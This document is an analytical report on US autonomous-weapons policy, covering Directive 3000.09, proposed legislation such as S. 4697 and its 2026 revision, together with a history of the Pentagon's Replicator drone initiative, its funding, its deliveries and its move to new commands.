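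The case for a flexible word is that weapons differ. A crew defending a ship from missiles may have seconds to react, and a fixed delay could get them killed. A commander planning an attack near a town can take much longer. This is a good reason not to set one rule for all weapons, but it does not explain why the Pentagon could not set a minimum for each class. Many of the directive's tests also depend on what the commander intended. They can catch a weapon that exceeds its orders, but the directive relies on the law of war and the rules of engagement to address reckless orders.

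Human Rights Watch (2023) objected to the weapons themselves and called the directive an inadequate response to their ethical, legal and security risks. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the text with Human Rights Watch, warned that the directive could make such weapons easier to develop. The former official's account supports that prediction, since correcting a false belief that autonomous weapons were banned would tend to lead to more of them. The two sides mainly disagree about whether that increase would be bad.

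### Whether Replicator's speed weakens review

Hicks announced Replicator seven months after signing the directive. Critics fear that fielding thousands of weapons in two years would overwhelm the people who test and review them.

Officials review each type of weapon once, not each copy, so building more copies does not by itself require more reviews. A hurried programme cannot avoid review by calling its weapons prototypes, because the directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, however the Pentagon acquired it. Many loitering munitions would not need senior review if an operator always picked the target.

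Frequent software changes are a harder problem. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the sensors of autonomous weapons stop recognising them. Engineers write an update that troops need at once. But the updated weapons might also attack something that merely looks like a tank with tyres on it, so somebody has to test the change and may have to repeat the legal review. Under the directive, a substantial change to the algorithms also sends the weapon back to the senior officials. The directive therefore calls for both fast updates and careful review, and cheap drones facing an inventive enemy would need both constantly.

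Hicks answered that the department had to be both rapid and responsible, a point she repeated at the October 2024 forum. Outsiders cannot check whether it was. The Congressional Research Service found in 2019 that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review, and in January 2023 a Pentagon official would not discuss individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) noted that the department was still saying little in June 2026 about how it applied the directive. There is no public evidence that Replicator weakened the reviews, but the department's secrecy would probably keep any such evidence hidden.

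### The 2026 rewrite

Internal policy is also easy to change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In late July Tan described the update as pending, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since.

Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth in a 12 June letter how the department would limit the risks of such a fast revision. He warned that weaker safeguards could cause deaths among civilians and friendly troops, DefenseScoop reported. Host countries might then restrict American bases, giving enemies a reason to cause such accidents by deceiving the weapons. The argument for the order is that AI has changed greatly since January 2023, and annual reviews could tighten rules as well as loosen them.

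Proposals also differ on what the new version should cover. Tan wants to tighten the existing definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further and treat the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The argument for this is that software that proposes targets can shape a decision well before anyone launches a munition. But such a broad definition could subject a lot of ordinary military software to weapons rules.

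### Putting the rules into law

Congress could make the rules harder to rewrite. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that stresses human judgment but largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

A stricter proposal is S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate on 8 June. It copies much of Directive 3000.09 and requires weapons to comply with the pathway, which it identifies by Hicks's 2021 memo. It also specifies the version in effect on 1 January 2025, so a later administration could not escape the requirement by rewriting the document. The bill differs from the directive on several points:

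| Issue | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | S. 4697 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels" of judgment by commanders and operators | A designated commander has "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" |
| Semi-autonomous weapons exempt from senior review | Those with no mode intended for autonomous use | Those that lack the capability for autonomous use |
| Lost contact with an uncrewed weapon | No specific rule | The weapon may not select new targets for itself |
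| Defence of bases in densely populated areas | Exempt from senior review | Needs senior review |
| Waiver for urgent need | Yes | None |

The provision in the second row would close the gap Tan describes by requiring review of any weapon able to choose its own targets, whatever the military intended. The bill would also require records detailed enough for investigators to reconstruct an attack, and would forbid using AI to remove humans from decisions on nuclear weapons. Its accountability rule is weaker than it looks, because the designated commander is the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon, who may be far from the fighting and know little about a particular strike.

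The rule on lost contact would probably restrict the military most. In the earlier example, once jamming had cut the link, the munition could finish attacking a tank the operator had already picked, but it could not search the road for another. That would reduce the risk of a mistaken attack that nobody could stop. It would also rule out autonomous targeting in the conditions that, according to the former official in War on the Rocks, had made such weapons necessary.

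## Replicator: the plan for thousands of cheap autonomous systems and what it delivered

On 28 August 2023 Hicks told a defence industry conference in Washington that the Pentagon would field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems (ones cheap enough for a commander to risk losing) in more than one domain of warfare within 18 to 24 months. That set the deadline between February and August 2025. *DOD reveals new initiative to rapidly mass-produce autonomous weapon systems* (Bertuca, 2023) reports that Hicks wanted "small, smart, cheap and many" weapons to offset China's advantage in numbers.

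Hicks later said each system would cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars rather than millions. That ruled out the larger drones the Air Force was developing to fly alongside its fighters.

Hicks also wanted to prove that the Pentagon could take a product from prototype to mass production, and then repeat the process with another kind of weapon. The name Replicator referred to both aims. Sherman, her speechwriter, chose it with the replicators of *Star Trek* in mind.

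### Planning in secret

Most of what is public about the planning comes from Hicks and Sherman. Their history wrongly dates the first meeting of Replicator's leaders and a speech Hicks gave about its progress to 2025. The meeting took place in 2023 and the speech in 2024.

The idea for Replicator came from Joy Shanaberger, Hicks's adviser on innovation, in June 2023. An innovation steering group that Hicks had set up in 2021 was working slowly through a long list of barriers. The teams Hicks had sent to rescue individual late programmes had done better. Shanaberger concluded that the department's leaders should concentrate on delivering one product, and that wider reform might follow.

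Replicator built on two other reforms. The joint field experiments that Hicks had backed supplied some tested candidate systems. In April 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had made the head of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into military use, report directly to him. He gave the job to Doug Beck, a former Apple executive, who wanted the unit to concentrate on a few large problems.

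Drones were an obvious choice because Indo-Pacific Command, which would lead any war with China, had put them at the top of its list of what it wanted DIU to speed up. Michael Horowitz, who advised the Pentagon on future forces, and his team checked whether the services already had enough suitable designs under way. Their analysis shaped the figure of "multiple thousands".

Hicks kept the plan from most of the department because she had seen other officials water down their leaders' ideas. Her staff consulted some experts and advisers in the services, but the service secretaries' offices received the full speech only the evening before she gave it. The secrecy protected the target, but it left the organisations that would have to buy the drones little time to object to it or adopt it as their goal, and some people in the Pentagon complained.

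### Who decided and who bought

The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps bought the systems for Replicator, which was not a new office or programme. DIU coordinated the work, a role Hicks called the "engine room". She and Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the main decisions in a higher-level version of the steering group, which met every quarter. Beck chaired a working group that met monthly in between.

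Replicator left the buying to the military services because Senate appropriators preferred it and because Hicks wanted to change how the services behaved. Robert Gates had used a central task force to rush surveillance aircraft to Iraq and Afghanistan, but Hicks and Sherman argue that such efforts brought little lasting change to the offices that normally buy weapons.

Replicator saved time mostly by running approvals in parallel. Normally a combatant command confirms that a system meets a military need, then passes a memo to the Joint Staff, which passes it to one of the services. Replicator's officials put all three on a secure call together. Agreeing on needs and choosing systems can take the Pentagon one to two years, but these officials had about three months.

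The Defense Innovation Unit's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023) describes how officials selected the drones. They worked out with Indo-Pacific Command which missions the drones should perform, surveyed what the services were already developing, and scored the candidates to decide which to accelerate first. DIU also invited companies to propose new designs. Weapons were still subject to the testing and review that Directive 3000.09 requires.

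### The systems and their makers

Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023. The Pentagon announced it in May 2024 and delivered the first units later that month. For some time the only system it named was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition that Ukraine had used and the US Army was already preparing to buy, so critics called Replicator redundant. Hicks replied that the initiative existed to speed up good ideas already in progress (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon No. 2 Hicks defends her Replicator drone initiative after Hill scrutiny*). She had a point, since the manufacturer had been producing Switchblades in single digits, as Aditi Kumar, formerly DIU's second-in-command, recalled at a public discussion, Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025).

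Officials and former officials have since named several more:

| System | Purpose | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | Loitering munition | Army |
| Ghost-X and C-100 | Small reconnaissance drones | Army |
| Altius-600 | Loitering munition | Marine Corps |
| Enterprise Test Vehicle | Cheaper long-range strike, still in development | Air Force |
| Uncrewed surface vessels | Small craft for an uncrewed fleet | Navy |

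Ghost-X and the C-100 belonged to a second group, which the Pentagon announced in November 2024. For that group, the Pentagon put more emphasis on software to keep drones in contact and let different types work together. Hicks paid for the software centrally but told anyone who nominated a new drone to find the money for it, so that they would have a stake in its success.

The department said that month that it had considered more than 500 companies and given contracts to over 30, three quarters of which were not traditional defence contractors. More than 50 others were working as subcontractors. The figures do not include how much money the newcomers received or how many drones they built. The advocacy group Public Citizen saw the newcomers as part of the problem and called Replicator a "mad dash for Silicon Valley's AI weapons", Axios reported.

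### Where the money came from

Replicator was to cost about $1 billion, split evenly between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, Inside Defense reported in March 2024. Hicks could not put it in the 2024 budget request, which had gone to Congress months before the launch. She planned to use money already set aside for the chosen systems and to reprogram other funds from underspent accounts.

Congress then passed the 2024 budget six months late. While they waited, Pentagon officials asked to move unused money from 2023. Senate appropriators sped this up by cancelling the funds the Pentagon had offered and appropriating them again for Replicator in the 2024 defence act, which avoided the usual review by four committees. The act's explanatory statement acknowledged "more than $200,000,000". Hicks and Sherman say the true total was higher, and the Pentagon and Congress withheld the details because the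 budget lines would have revealed which weapons the Pentagon was buying.

The second year went worse, as Congress passed no regular defence budget for 2025 and funded the whole year through a continuing resolution. A budget law signed on 4 July 2025 contained $500 million for attritable autonomous systems, which Hicks and Sherman take to be Replicator's missing money. If they are right, about half the planned funding became law less than two months before the deadline.

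They also write in their history that Hicks had publicly put the cost at "about 0.5 percent of the Defense budget". Half a percent of the 2024 request would be $4.2 billion, more than eight times what Replicator was to cost in a year. In November 2023 she actually said "something like less than 0.5 percent", according to the Department of Defense transcript *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Media Round Table*. She was describing the kind of cheap system she wanted, and she declined to treat Replicator as a budget line with its own cost. By August 2024 she was using 0.059 percent, which matches $500 million a year.

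### Complaints about secrecy

In October 2023 Representative Mike Gallagher opened a hearing of the House Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation by asking what Replicator was and whether it could work. He also warned the Pentagon not to pay for it with money meant for long-range missiles. Hicks promised that the Pentagon would not, and after a classified briefing Gallagher said the effort was moving in the right direction.

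Companies were harder to satisfy because they wanted to show investors that orders were coming. That December, executives who had just met Hicks in California complained anonymously to Politico, which used the words "disorganized and confusing" in its headline. Hicks approved the first systems the same week but could not tell the executives.

Hicks's defence was that China should know the drones were coming and when, but not which ones or how US forces would use them. Within days of the launch, China's state broadcaster aired a programme on Replicator in which a presenter stood beside a hologram of Hicks. Public evidence does not establish whether the plan deterred anyone.

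Some of the silence had administrative causes. DIU had never had the authority to classify information, so another office had to write the rules on what officials could reveal, and that office did not finish until spring 2024. The department also checked suppliers' defences against hackers before naming the suppliers.

In August 2024 Hicks complained that her department had given Congress nearly 40 briefings on Replicator in less than a year, and said it could not do that for everything it wanted to do. A year later the Congressional Research Service reported that some members still had trouble getting information, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative*. Hicks and Sherman now concede that announcing the total cost and the funding plan earlier might have prevented some of the criticism.

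### Hundreds delivered, thousands on contract

The best public evidence on deliveries comes from T.S. Allen, an Army officer who directed Replicator 1, the drone effort, at DIU until early summer 2025. At the Brookings event that August, he said the military had received hundreds of drones by the time he left, and thousands more were on contract and "still rolling off the assembly line". The Washington Times (2025) interviewed a dozen people and also concluded that only hundreds had reached troops by the deadline.

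The exact number is secret, and there is less evidence than the number of reports suggests. The Congressional Research Service took its figure from one unnamed former official, and other reports repeated it. Allen's count also stops about two months early. The Belfer Center's September 2025 study, *Is Replicator Replicable?*, cites DIU as reporting that Replicator was on track as of August.

Replicator probably missed its target. Going from hundreds of systems to several thousand in two months would have been a remarkable jump, and the department did not announce a success, though it had every reason to. Hegseth told Congress in 2025 that Replicator had made "enormous strides toward delivering and fielding multiple thousands" of systems, without saying that it had fielded them. Hicks and Sherman say the effort was on track when they left in January 2025. They say they do not know whether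 it met the deadline, and suggest it may have reached the number since.

Allen counted the result as "mission accomplished", largely because of the contracts. That is too generous by the standard Hicks set in November 2023. She told reporters to judge Replicator by whether the department fielded thousands of systems in 18 to 24 months, and drones still on order have not been fielded.

The drones that did arrive were useful, at least in training. Allen described an Army brigade that had no modern drones when its commander took over. It received Switchblades, Ghost-Xs and C-100s, which were among its most lethal weapons in exercises. The commander's staff then spent about an hour telling Allen's team what still needed fixing.

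### Why deliveries were slow

People who worked on Replicator disagree about what went wrong, and often blame each other. Several told The Washington Times that DIU had favoured young firms whose products were still prototypes. Kumar accepted at Brookings that some of the choices had not succeeded within two years, but argued that the country would need the factories those firms were building. These views can both be right, because a two-year deadline is poorly suited to a company that has not yet built its production line.

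Price was another problem. Kumar contrasted drones costing $150,000 to $200,000 with a newer American design, copied from Iran's Shahed, that has a target price of $10,000 to $50,000. At the higher prices, Replicator's whole $1 billion would have bought about 5,000 to 6,700 drones, with nothing left for boats, software or testing. That would have reached "multiple thousands", but not the quantities in use in Ukraine. Allen thought ground forces alone needed about ten times what Replicator delivered.

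Kumar said that when Hicks announced the target "we all went to hardware", but that the real challenge turned out to be software. A commander cannot direct a thousand drones one by one, and drones from different makers do not automatically share information or divide up a task. Kumar said the difficulty rises sharply beyond about 30 systems operating together. Before engineers could work on this properly, the team spent about six months gathering test and operational data from around the department. Hicks had tried to solve the problem of scattered data with her data decrees in 2021. Nobody had decided which service would own and maintain the shared software afterwards.

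One former official told The Washington Times that after the administration changed, the new leadership treated Replicator as a low priority because it came from the Biden administration. Another said the services bought fewer drones during the transition and DIU had to make up some of the difference. Hicks had left the buying to the services so that the change would last, but her design worked only while someone senior made them buy.

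None of these explanations involves a shortage of parts. Kumar said the orders were too small to test US supply chains, but orders in the hundreds of thousands would. Batteries are one weak point because, according to Allen, China and Malaysia process most of the minerals in them.

### Whether it changed how the Pentagon buys

Replicator's defenders say it was meant to show the department how to buy faster as well as to deliver drones. Hicks said in August 2024 that officials had signed some competitive contracts three to four months after Congress provided the money, about two thirds faster than usual. Allen expects the largest effect to be at sea, where the Navy used DIU's contracting method to order uncrewed boats and the software to run them from companies it might not otherwise have reached.

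Hicks had talked about a repeatable process since 2023, so this was not an excuse invented afterwards. But her successors do not accept that they are repeating that process. After Hegseth announced an overhaul of weapons buying in November 2025, Beck welcomed it as taking DIU's work further. The Pentagon then told The Washington Times (2025) that Replicator had not been a template. It called the initiative "one of many case studies" in going around the normal system, which Hegseth meant to replace.

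The Belfer Center study left open whether the Replicator process was sustainable. Hicks read weekly reports on Replicator and chaired its main meetings, and a deputy secretary can give that much attention to very few products. When a reporter raised this in 2023, she replied that leadership always matters and that the right incentives would keep the work going.

Spending on cheap drones has grown. Hicks and Sherman estimate, from their own reading of the July 2025 law, that it provided $4 billion to $8 billion to expand the kinds of systems Replicator had chosen. That November, the Army secretary said the service wanted to buy at least a million drones in two to three years. Replicator may have helped by giving officials contracts and suppliers to build on. Hicks deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much, because the war in Ukraine would have pushed the Pentagon the same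 way without Replicator.

### Replicator 2

The process did repeat once, in September 2024, when Austin announced Replicator 2, which would defend "our most critical installations and force concentrations" against small drones. He had commanded troops in Iraq when cheap roadside bombs were killing them, and saw small drones as a similar threat. Drones had also been appearing over military bases in the United States.

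Hicks had learned from the first launch, so she and Grady asked the services and combatant commands to help weigh several possible subjects before Austin chose one. She also called each service secretary before Austin signed the order.

In August 2025, Hegseth gave Replicator 2's resources to a new counter-drone task force, Joint Interagency Task Force 401. In January 2026, nearly 16 months after Austin's announcement, the task force announced its first Replicator 2 purchase, to counter drones over the US homeland. Replicator 1's first deliveries had come about nine months after its launch.

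### From DIU to a new command

Replicator 1 also moved at the end of its two years, from DIU to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new body within Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's elite units. The Pentagon said this would speed up buying. Some insiders told The Washington Times that it would make the programme less accessible to the other services, while others pointed to the command's long record of developing equipment. Beck resigned in August 2025, and by November the steering group that Hicks had chaired appeared to have lost its role.

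The work continued after the reshuffle. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads Indo-Pacific Command and was Replicator 1's main customer, said in December 2025 that it was "very much alive" and that his forces were using it in exercises.

Hegseth has since centralised the Pentagon's drone work further. In July 2026 he ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. Owen West took leave from running DIU to set it up.

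*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that sets the timetable for the command. West's team is to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December and send President Trump a nominee to lead it by 7 January 2027. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new unified combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

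Hicks did nearly the opposite. She avoided creating an organisation and left the services in charge of buying, whereas Hegseth wants a command with its own "service-like authorities". The command should find it easier to handle shared software, which no single service had a reason to own. It will find it harder to persuade the services to make room for its drones in their own budgets, training and plans. Hicks had hoped to bring about that change by making the services do the buying.
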